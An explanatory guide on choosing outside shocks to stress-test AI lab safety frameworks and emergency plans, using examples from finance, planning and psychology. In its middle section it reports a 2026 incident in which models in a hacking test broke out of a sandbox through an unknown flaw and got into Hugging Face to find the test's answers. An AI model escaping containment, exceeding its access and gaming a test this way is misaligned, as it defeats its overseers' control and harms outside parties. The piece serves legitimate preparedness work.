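# Choosing outside shocks to stress-test AI safety plans and lab policies

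## What a shock is and what a stress test of a safety plan does

AI developers and governments write *safety plans* for handling dangerous AI. A safety plan may be a plan for releasing one particular model, a government's plan for an AI emergency, or a *frontier safety framework*, which is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its framework a responsible scaling policy. A *stress test* tries out a safety plan against a severe imagined event, called the *shock*, to find where the plan fails. Most of what the test can reveal depends on the choice of shock.

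An invented lab, Northmoor, sells access to its models over the internet. Its managers plan to withdraw a released model within a day if it turns out to be dangerous, for example because it finds and exploits security holes faster than anyone can patch them. In a tabletop test of the plan, the managers learn that their newest model is dangerous in this way and that three weeks ago thieves copied its *weights*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Withdrawal now achieves much less than the managers intended. Switching off Northmoor's servers cuts off its customers, some of whom were using the model to find and fix their own security holes, but the thieves can still run their copy.

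Withdrawing an AI system can work as long as nobody else has a copy. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) deactivated a research prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the readiness of the US federal government, notes that officials may also need to halt the deployment of a dangerous system quickly, and that they might need to know where the major data centres are and how to shut one down fast. That plan would also fail if there were a stolen copy on a machine that officials did not know about.

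One way to run such a test is a *tabletop exercise*, a guided discussion in which participants take roles and respond to an unfolding imagined crisis. Much of the vocabulary comes from emergency planning. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US manual for such exercises, an *inject* is an event that the organisers introduce to the players to represent "non-playing entities", the people and organisations that matter to the scenario but aren't taking part. The *control team* runs the exercise, releases the injects and decides what the players' actions achieve. At Northmoor, the shock is the theft, and the injects might be an alert from the security staff at nine o'clock and a journalist's phone call at ten.

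Stress-testing a plan differs from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and a lab can be very good at red-teaming without ever having stress-tested its plan. In *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, a New York Times article of August 2026, Sheera Frenkel described how the Israeli firm Irregular tests a model's hacking skills. The testers tell the model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and score it on the techniques it tries or on how well it hacks the target. The result is a fact about the model. A stress test of Northmoor's plan examines a document and the people who have to act on it, so it could run without any model. It begins roughly where red-teaming stops, when everybody knows that the model is dangerous and has to work out who does what by tonight.

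A shock also doesn't have to be likely. Bank supervisors have worked this way for years. The US central bank tests the country's large banks, 32 of them in 2026, against an imaginary recession and estimates their losses and remaining capital. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), share prices fall about 58 percent within three quarters, unemployment climbs from 4.5 to 10 percent and house prices drop by 30 percent. The Fed states that neither this scenario nor its mild baseline, which stays close to what private economists expect, is a forecast. A bank that runs out of capital in the test has too little for that kind of recession, whether or not one comes.

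So "nobody has ever stolen our weights" is a poor reply from a Northmoor manager. The test has established that withdrawal works only while Northmoor holds the sole copy, and that stays true however good its security is. The odds of a theft come back in later, when the managers decide how much money the finding deserves. (A shock does have to be plausible, which is a weaker demand than being likely.)

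### Outside of what?

An *outside* or *exogenous* shock is an event that the people under test can neither cause nor prevent within the exercise. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the idea a useful place in a RAND study of 2003 on long-term policy, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They sort an analysis into four boxes:

- L, the levers: actions that the decisionmakers can take. For Northmoor, withdrawing the model.
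- X, the exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decisionmakers' control that may still decide whether their strategy succeeds. Here, the theft.
- R, the relationships: how one thing leads to another, such as what thieves and customers do after a withdrawal.
- M, the measures by which people judge the result, perhaps the number of systems that attackers break into.

The second half of the definition of X excludes events that don't matter to the plan. A flood in a city where Northmoor has neither staff nor servers is beyond its control, but it is useless as a shock because nothing in the plan depends on it. X can also include human factors. In the RAND study's worked example, which is about environmental sustainability, X includes the values and capabilities of future decisionmakers, along with pollution and population growth.

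But whether an event is under control depends on whose control is meant. The Open University's teaching material on systems borrows an example from the writer Geoffrey Vickers, in which a teacher sees a school as a place of education and another set of professionals sees it as a generator of sewage. Both are right, because observers draw a system's boundary according to what they want to know about it, and they can't tell what lies outside until they have drawn it. The designer of a stress test therefore has to decide whose choices the test covers. The table shows how the same three events move between inside and outside the system as the Northmoor exercise changes.

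| Who plays, and from when | The chief executive delays the withdrawal | Thieves copy the weights | A rival releases a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment team only, after the theft | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Northmoor's leadership, after the theft | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Northmoor's leadership, from six months before the theft | Inside | Partly inside | Outside |
| Leaders of several labs, after the theft | Inside | Outside | Inside |

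Whether a shock counts as outside therefore depends on when the exercise starts as well as who is playing. If play starts six months earlier, the players can spend money on security and might prevent the theft. Players can also be to blame for an outside shock. The theft may stem from a security budget that Northmoor's managers cut last year. In an exercise that starts this morning, it is still an outside shock because no player can restore last year's budget, but the control team would mislead the managers by letting them treat it as bad luck.

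### The objection from endogenous risk

Some economists would say that focusing on outside shocks misses the main source of danger. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) divided shocks into those from outside a system and those the system generates and amplifies itself. They argued that the second kind does the most damage in financial markets.

Their first example is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge in London. When it opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails, and it then stayed shut for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly to the left and right, with a force of about 25 newtons, once a second. If a thousand people stepped independently, their pushes should cancel out, and the chance of them all falling into step would be negligible. But when the bridge moves, everyone shifts their footing at the same moment to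 keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further and makes them shift again. In tests after the closure, the movement grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then sharply when ten more were added. A gust of wind may start the wobble, but the wobble continues long after the gust ends.

The stock market crash of 1987 had the same structure. Funds holding around $100 billion followed *portfolio insurance*, a set of trading rules under which they sold shares as prices fell. The market dropped about 10 percent over three days in mid-October. The rules then required about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion. On Monday the 19th they still had the rest to sell, and the market could not absorb it. The rules would have been reasonable protection for one small fund, but they failed because so many funds followed them at once.

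*Endogenous and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) puts the idea in mathematical terms. How risky people think the market is determines what they do, and what they do determines how risky it actually is. The function *f* takes perceived risk to actual risk. In equilibrium the two are equal, so risk is a *fixed point* of *f*, a level *r* with *f*(*r*) = *r*, and this equation has no term for an outside event.

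Reactions usually cancel out. The Systemic Risk Centre, a British research centre, points out that the same news leads one trader to sell and another to buy. Danielsson and Shin say the danger arises when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. They add that this matters most when nearly everyone holds the same view and has taken a similar position. AI labs plausibly meet both conditions. If a rival announces a sudden jump in capability, Northmoor might respond by cutting its safety testing from eight weeks to three, and the rival might hear of this and cut its own. A test that imposed the rival's announcement but held everything else fixed would miss these harmful cuts, just as testing a model of the bridge against storms alone would not have been enough. Danielsson and Shin likewise argue that a simulated shock to banks should not assume that all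 other market conditions stay the same.

Their paper already contains most of a good reply. Even the wobble needed a gust of wind to start it. In their account of the 1998 collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose strategy many others had copied, it was only a matter of time before "a small outside shock" sent everything into reverse. So the designer can impose the first event from outside and let the reactions follow from play, instead of assuming that nothing else changes. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* allows for games like this, in which organisers decide the consequences of players' actions as they go instead of scripting them beforehand.

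This reply only works, though, if the people who react are in the room or the control team plays them with some freedom. If only Northmoor's staff take part and an organiser reads the rival's moves from a prepared sheet, the exercise is what Danielsson and Shin call roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel, while the situation the players are preparing for is closer to poker. The bridge also suggests that the choice of trigger can matter less than designers think, since few gusts would have done much with 100 people on it, but almost any would have with 200. A designer who suspects this kind of failure should probably spend less time choosing between two announcements and more on deciding how close the rivals are at the start and how many of them have the same plan. That holds especially for slow build-ups. The funds that copied Long-Term Capital Management took on more and more debt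 over several calm years. Players can't re-enact that in an afternoon, so the build-up has to be part of the starting scenario.

### Cases where the line is hard to draw

The trigger in the Fed's 2026 recession scenario, an abrupt fall in investors' appetite for risk, is hard to classify as an outside shock. It comes from outside any one bank, but it is part of the market's own behaviour, so a test of the whole market that simply imposed it would leave out what caused it.

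Suppose Northmoor's head of safety resigns in protest over a rushed release. The resignation is partly her doing and partly the lab's, because the lab decided to rush the release. The RAND study has a similar problem with economic growth, which depends partly on environmental policy. It treats only a base rate as exogenous, meaning growth as it would be without environmental damage or any policy against it, and the model calculates the rest. A designer can split the resignation in the same way. If the rushed release happened before the exercise begins, the control team imposes the resignation, because no player can take the release back. If the players will decide on the release during the exercise, the control team imposes only the part they cannot affect (a competitor has offered her a job) and lets her answer depend on how they treat her.

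The security incident of July 2026 is a harder case, and it really happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent had entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company did not know which model was behind the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Staff had not anticipated that commercial AI providers' safety filters, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker, would block their requests for help analysing the attack. They instead analysed more than 17,000 logged events with an openly available model on their own machines.

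Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It had been running an internal test of hacking ability, called ExploitGym, on several models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and the prototype that it later locked away. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for them, worked their way to a machine with an internet connection, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

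For Hugging Face this was an outside shock by any standard. For OpenAI it came from inside: the company had chosen the test, built the environment and switched off the safeguards. It also looks preventable. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. (OpenAI overhauled its response system after the incident, so this is evidence that a lab could have stopped the models, and less clearly that the people on duty in July could have.)

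Whether OpenAI could still use such an event as an outside shock in a test of its own staff depends on which plan is under test. If the plan covers what to do after a breach (who calls the other company, who shuts the model down), the exercise can start with the call from Hugging Face and treat the break-in as something the players cannot change. But for the plan that is meant to contain models during testing, imposing the break-in would skip the part being tested. Under OpenAI's new procedure, as Axios describes it, responders who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A fair test of that procedure has to begin with the alert, before anyone knows whether it is real.

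A third party can make it even harder to tell whether a failure counts as inside or outside. Robinson (2026), comparing that summer's incidents for the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, separates the Hugging Face breach, which involved no outside testing firm, from a case at Meta, where the firm evaluating the model gave it internet access by misconfiguring the test. Meta's staff did not make that mistake, though a lab can choose its testers and ask to see their settings. The text of the plan is a better guide here than any general principle. If the plan gives the lab's staff the power and the duty to inspect a tester's set-up, the mistake counts as inside, because they could have caught it. It counts as outside, and makes a rather good shock, if the plan simply relies on the tester.

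### A working rule

Before choosing any shock, the designer can write one sentence that names the people whose choices the test covers, the moment from which it covers them and the plan they are following. For Northmoor, that sentence could be "This test covers the choices of the chief executive and the heads of safety, security and deployment, from the morning they learn of the theft, under the withdrawal plan." The designer can then ask, for each candidate event, whether anyone it names could cause or stop the event using the powers they have from that moment on.

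If nobody on the list controls an event, the control team may impose it. If somebody does, the event should happen only when the players' own actions lead to it, or the designer should openly redraw the boundary. If people on the list control only part of the event, the control team imposes the rest. The control team may therefore impose the theft, but a leak to the press by the head of security should happen only if the person in that role decides to leak.

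The rule has a loophole. A designer who sets a late enough start date can count all of a lab's own failures as outside events, and then test only how the lab cleans up after them. For anyone judging a test that others designed, the start date is therefore worth checking before the shocks.

With the boundary fixed, the rest of the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Find the beliefs about the world on which the plan depends.
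2. Gather candidate shocks by a stated rule, so that recent and vivid events do not fill the list, and cut it to a few.
3. Start from the plan's failure and work backwards, to catch shocks that the list has missed.
4. Set how severe each shock is, how fast it arrives and what it arrives with.
5. Specify it in detail: which capability jumped, who left, which law changed.
6. Turn it into injects, and check that nobody has made the test easy to pass.
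7. Work out how much the result can support.

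## Finding the assumptions in a plan that a shock could break

A shock can only expose a weakness in something the plan relies on, so the designer starts by reading the plan clause by clause and noting what must be true for each one to work.

One clause can rest on a lot. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one of them deals with a model that needs stronger safeguards than the company can put in place at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the member of staff in charge of the policy, may approve stopgaps such as blocking some of the model's answers. If no stopgap is good enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete its weights if the problem lies in security. For this to work:

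- somebody must notice that the safeguards fall short;
- the chief executive and the Officer must both be reachable;
- a less capable model must be ready to take over;
- nobody outside the company may hold a copy of the weights;
- the harm must stop once the model is gone.

A theft like the one at Northmoor would make the deletion pointless, though the clause doesn't mention theft. A reader can find most of these unstated conditions in an afternoon by stopping at every "we will" and adding "provided that".

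### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a formal version of this exercise for the US Army around 1990, as the end of the Cold War was upsetting the army's long-range plans. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) gives the full method. An assumption, in this scheme, is a statement about the future on which an organisation's plans rest. The planner then works through five steps:

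1. List the assumptions and mark those that are *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they turned out false.
2. Among these, mark the *vulnerable* ones, which plausible events could break within the plan's lifetime.
3. For each vulnerable assumption, name *signposts*: events or thresholds that show it is starting to fail.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make the failure less likely.
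5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation for the failure if it comes anyway.

The designer of a stress test needs the marked list of assumptions and the signposts. A shock is an event that breaks a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption. Managers do the shaping and hedging after they have seen the plan fail. At Northmoor, tighter security would be a shaping action, and an agreement with other labs on whom to warn after a theft would be a hedging action.

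For an AI plan, "within the plan's lifetime" should mean for as long as the lab is exposed to the consequences of its decisions, however often it rewrites the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fourth revision since February, with gaps of about four to six weeks between versions. Very few disasters look plausible within six weeks, but thieves can keep a stolen model for good, and customers may use a released one for a year.

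### What the labs have put in writing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has a clause on incidents that version 3.4 lacks. In it, Anthropic promised internal procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a danger threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and handling severe weaknesses in released models, if necessary by restricting access. It also promised to run exercises to prepare staff.

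The company may still be rehearsing, since Anthropic now limits the policy to its most central measures and deals with further legal requirements in separate documents. But version 3.4 of the policy contains nothing about who acts when weights go missing, so a designer should ask for the working procedures before choosing shocks.

The texts also treat slowing down differently. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. A footnote in version 2.2 made an exception: Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the 2026 rewrite, says the policy had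 always contained language of this kind, although readers could easily take it for a binding promise.

Version 3 moved the rivals from the footnote to the centre of the policy. The promises to delay now apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In version 3.4 Anthropic distinguishes these situations:

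- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
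- A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will try hard to match it but doesn't promise to delay.

This list leaves out an obvious candidate for a shock, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. It does promise that if it goes ahead largely because rivals would create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on the policy, must explicitly approve the risk report. A designer could test this promise by giving both bodies a weekend to decide.

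A lab can also be more cautious than its written policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A test of the written policy must still let the players decide whether to pause. Anthropic may soon supplement that policy with a framework on the pace of development, which it plans to have by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Every list of assumptions should include the version number of the plan it came from.

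OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses about rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on what others do. If several labs may loosen their rules when one rival does, a single careless release could lead the others to loosen theirs, the kind of mutual reaction that Danielsson and Shin warned about in finance.

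To prepare for incidents, OpenAI promised regular safety drills in its original framework of December 2023. The 2025 version mostly covers the reports and safeguards that staff must have ready before a release. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds and draws up a response when its tests show that a model has reached one. It also aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unresolved risk to public safety. Those procedures begin with the lab's own test results. An outside shock is more likely to begin with a phone call from a stranger, so the designer should check whether the plan includes a procedure that starts with such a call.

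### What the incident laws require

Plans also depend on public authorities. According to CalMatters (2025), California's SB 53 requires large AI developers, from 1 January 2026, to publish frameworks that include how they respond to critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

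Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Northmoor's managers might not have to report a theft to the state when they discover it. Even if someone has been hurt, the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so the report of a theft that went unnoticed for three weeks could reach the Office 36 days after the theft happened.

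New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The report is short. IRMI lists its contents as the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. New York's law is more demanding about safety plans, in which developers must describe their measures in "detail", a word that legislators added late in the negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). That requirement should help someone designing a stress test, because assumptions are harder to find in vague clauses.

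The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. It is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

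All of these deadlines bind the developer, but they help the public only if someone at the receiving office reads the report, understands it, and has the staff and powers to act on it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the state's system is meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", but filing reports would only track them. Other labs cannot count on seeing the reports, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. In an exercise, the control team therefore shouldn't play the regulator as a competent official who responds immediately, unless it has grounds for thinking that a real one would.

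### Northmoor's six assumptions

Northmoor's plan is about as detailed as a real framework, and its managers revise it once a year. The plan names the head of safety as its safety officer. The table lists the six assumptions that matter most, with the clause behind each and a signpost for it.

| Assumption | Clause in Northmoor's plan | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Scheduled evaluations catch a dangerous capability before release | "We test every new model for eight weeks and release it only if it stays below our danger thresholds." | Outsiders get a released model to do something that Northmoor's testers could not |
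| A2. Only Northmoor holds the weights | "We keep the weights on our own servers and delete them if a model is too dangerous to keep." | Somebody opens a decoy file of fake weights |
| A3. The named safety officer and deputies are there to decide | "The safety officer, or one of her two deputies, orders the withdrawal of a model." | A deputy leaves and nobody fills the post |
| A4. Reporting rules stay in force | "We report critical incidents to the authorities by the legal deadline, so that they can warn others." | Congress schedules a vote on overriding state AI laws |
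| A5. No rival releases an equal model without safeguards | "We hold back any model above a danger threshold until its safeguards are ready." | A rival announces a release date but no safety tests |
| A6. Withdrawing access ends the danger | "We withdraw a dangerous model within a day." | Harmful programs that the model wrote turn up on other people's machines |

**A1** is the easiest assumption to identify, because the clause makes release depend on a test, which must be both on time and accurate. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The three-day delay hardly matters,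 but accuracy is a harder problem. In February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could do an entry-level researcher's work, and said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked. A schedule also works only if capability grows fairly smoothly between tests. Even then, testing before release may be too late, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test.

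For **A2**, the designer should look at what the security plan leaves out. In version 2.2 Anthropic set a security standard against most thieves but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. It reasoned that the models covered by the standard would not add much to what the state-level attackers could already do. That may well have been right for those models, but anyone the standard excludes could still break A2. The decoy in the table comes from Anthropic's October 2024 proposal to plant fake weights to detect intruders.

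**A3** comes from asking who has to act. At least one of the three people who can order the withdrawal must be employed by Northmoor that day, reachable and willing to give the order. Many real clauses name fewer people than Northmoor's. Both versions of Anthropic's policy give the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the clause that creates the Officer's post mentions no deputy.

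The wording behind **A4** is a promise any company would make, to obey the law, but it leaves Northmoor's managers relying on the law to determine when they must speak and who warns everybody else. If the rule disappeared, the plan would contain no deadline and no list of people to call. That could happen within a year. The US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a Senate draft would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

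The clause behind **A5** doesn't mention rivals, so a reader finds the assumption only by asking what holding a model back is supposed to achieve. Holding it back keeps a dangerous capability out of circulation as long as nobody else supplies it. Once a rival does, Northmoor's managers have to choose between keeping a promise that now protects fewer people and breaking it. They haven't written an exception for this situation into their policy, as the large labs have.

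A6 failed in the tabletop exercise because A2 had failed first. It also depends on A5, since attackers who lose Northmoor's model can switch to a rival's equally capable model. A6 can fail even when A2 and A5 hold, because programs the model has already written keep running without it. So the six assumptions are not independent, and a theft breaks at least two of them. A designer who picks one shock per assumption may accidentally test A6 several times.

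The designer can rule out other candidates by applying Dewar's marks. For example, the plan assumes that Northmoor's data centre has electricity. A power cut is quite plausible, but the assumption isn't load-bearing for the withdrawal clause, because a power cut would itself take the model out of service.

### Assumptions that nobody notices

This method can miss assumptions that nobody notices, because nobody writes them down. Hugging Face's staff presumably never wrote "commercial AI providers will answer our questions about an attack", and they discovered that they had relied on this assumption when the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. A careful reading of their plan might not have revealed it, but anyone who had tried to analyse a sample of attack logs with the same tools would have found it in minutes. For clauses that staff have to carry out quickly, a short rehearsal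 with the real tools is therefore more useful than another reading.

Outside readers help because they don't take for granted what everybody at the lab does, but they need to be asked what would have to be true for each clause to work. Neither of the outside reviews in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy asks for this. One is a review of the company's risk reports, by people who must have no financial interest in the company and must understand how evaluations can mislead. The other is a yearly third-party review of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The *embedded evaluators* that Anthropic's chief executive describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) may be better placed, since they are outsiders with access like an employee's. They will probably also pick up the lab's habits of thought after a while, so it would make sense to ask them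 for their list of assumptions early.

Older versions of a plan are also an easy place to find assumptions. When a clause disappears, as the promise of readiness exercises did between versions 2.2 and 3.4, the designer can ask what now serves its purpose. If the answer is that everyone knows what to do, the designer can add that to the list of assumptions.

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a different remedy, the *premortem*, in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article. The leader tells the team that the plan has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, then reads out their reasons in turn. This lets people criticise the plan without seeming disloyal, and they can impress their colleagues by doing it well. Reverse stress testing also starts from failure, but works back to the events that would cause it. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tried the premortem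 on a plan for a flu epidemic and found that it lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful against complacency, but it is weaker evidence that people find the flaws that matter.

Suppose that Northmoor's managers hold a premortem, and a junior engineer writes that the security team couldn't read its logs on the first night. The team uses Northmoor's newest model to analyse them, but the plan had told the team to switch that model off that afternoon. None of the six assumptions covers this exactly. The designer files it under A6, as a harmful effect of withdrawal that the plan ignores, and makes sure that the security team actually loses the model during the exercise.

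## Why recent and vivid events dominate the choice of shocks

Northmoor's designer now has six assumptions and needs events that would break them. The natural next step is to call a meeting and ask for ideas. In December 2026, people at that meeting would probably suggest a hacked power station, a model that escapes from a test and a theft from bank customers. These all resemble news stories from the past six months, and quite possibly nobody would mention that the safety officer might take another job.

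Psychologists call this *availability bias*, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, demonstrated it by playing volunteers recordings of 39 well-known people's names. Some recordings named 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others named 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Volunteers asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 volunteers were instead asked whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

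These volunteers had heard the complete list a moment earlier. The people at Northmoor's meeting have a harder task, because editors have already selected the events they hear about. Trying harder may not help them much. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether certain letters are more common in the first or third position of a word, rewarding accuracy had no effect on the bias.

Shocks also differ from names on a list because nobody can count them. Tversky and Kahneman offer an argument about one-off events but no experiment of their own. They suggest that people judge how likely such an event is by how easily they can think of a story that leads to it from the present. If no story comes to mind, the event seems more or less impossible. A single gripping story can make the event seem probable and make stories with other endings harder to think of. Exercise designers need this part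 of the theory most, but it has less evidence than the part about names.

### How the bias gets into an exercise

The bias toward recent and vivid events can enter during the brainstorm. When asked for shocks, people recall last month's news and then build on whichever suggestion came first. Tversky and Kahneman also expect people to imagine simple stories in which one obvious thing changes and opponents carry on as before. A brainstorm would therefore tend to miss how labs react to one another, the kind of effect Danielsson and Shin warn about in markets.

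Recent and vivid events can also influence the list when a sponsor, such as Northmoor's chief executive, approves it. A shock has to be plausible, and people judge plausibility partly by availability, as Tversky and Kahneman noted in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). A sponsor who says "That would never happen" may mean only that they can't think how it would. Sponsors may also limit how bad a shock can be. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people managing land on flood plains. These managers seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from floods they had recently lived through. Similarly, an executive who remembers a two-day outage might accept a three-day outage in an exercise but reject a month-long one.

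A related error makes detailed stories attractive. Compare these candidates:

- Thieves copy Northmoor's weights.
- A contractor whom Northmoor dismissed in the spring copies the weights and sells them to a ransomware gang.

The longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one, because the shorter one happens every time the longer one does. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is never more than P(A). If the chance of a theft this year is 5 percent and one theft in five would involve such a contractor and such a gang, the longer story has a chance of 1 percent. But many people will rate it as more likely, because its motive and buyer help them picture it. Tversky and Kahneman later named this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

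Players need details like these because they can't do much with an abstract theft. But the designer should describe every candidate shock in one plain line before anybody compares them, and add the contractor and the gang after choosing the theft.

### Terrorism in the United States, influenza in the United Kingdom

Governments have made lists of shocks for decades, and the history of two of them is well documented. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security used them to work out what police, fire and medical services should be able to do. According to GAO's *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), an audit for Congress, 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks, including ones using a nuclear device, anthrax, plague, nerve gas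 and contaminated food. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The list left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transport accidents.

Officials left those events out because they believed that the country already had well-tested responses to them, and that it knew far more about natural disasters than about terrorism. They also chose to look at consequences instead of probabilities because the odds of an attack were so uncertain. Some state and local officials still questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and why so many involved terrorists. One reason was that Congress and the president had told the department to put special emphasis on terrorism. Those orders may explain the list better than the planners' memories do, though September 11 was obviously a reason for the orders.

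The department derived more than 1,600 tasks from the scenarios and condensed the most important into 36 capabilities. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the terrorism scenarios skewed this list at the expense of other threats. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters, which suggests a smaller skew. Search and rescue, for example, is much the same whatever caused a building to collapse.

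The skew was worst in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism. GAO explains this by pointing out that nobody knows how to prevent a hurricane or an earthquake. But people can prevent explosions at chemical plants, and a list that included an industrial accident might well have called for more inspectors.

Britain's list failed more seriously. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, the government's risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. Officials put its likelihood at 3 percent a year because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. For infectious disease, the assessments contained only two worst-case scenarios, and in 2019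 they looked like this:

| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| What planners assumed about spread | Half the population falls ill | Basic contact tracing stops it |

British planners based the smaller scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, and assumed that the larger one could represent every kind of pandemic. COVID-19 came from a relative of the SARS virus but spread on the scale of influenza. Britain had planned for contact tracing in a small outbreak and for mass illness in a large one, but not for both together, so it had no system for tracing contacts on a national scale.

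Availability bias alone does not explain this. Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken more staff than she had. Hallett accepts that no government can foresee everything, but she rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen this pandemic, because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, were warnings of it. It was sensible to plan for influenza but a mistake to stop at two scenarios modelled on past outbreaks, which is close to what Kates saw on the flood plains.

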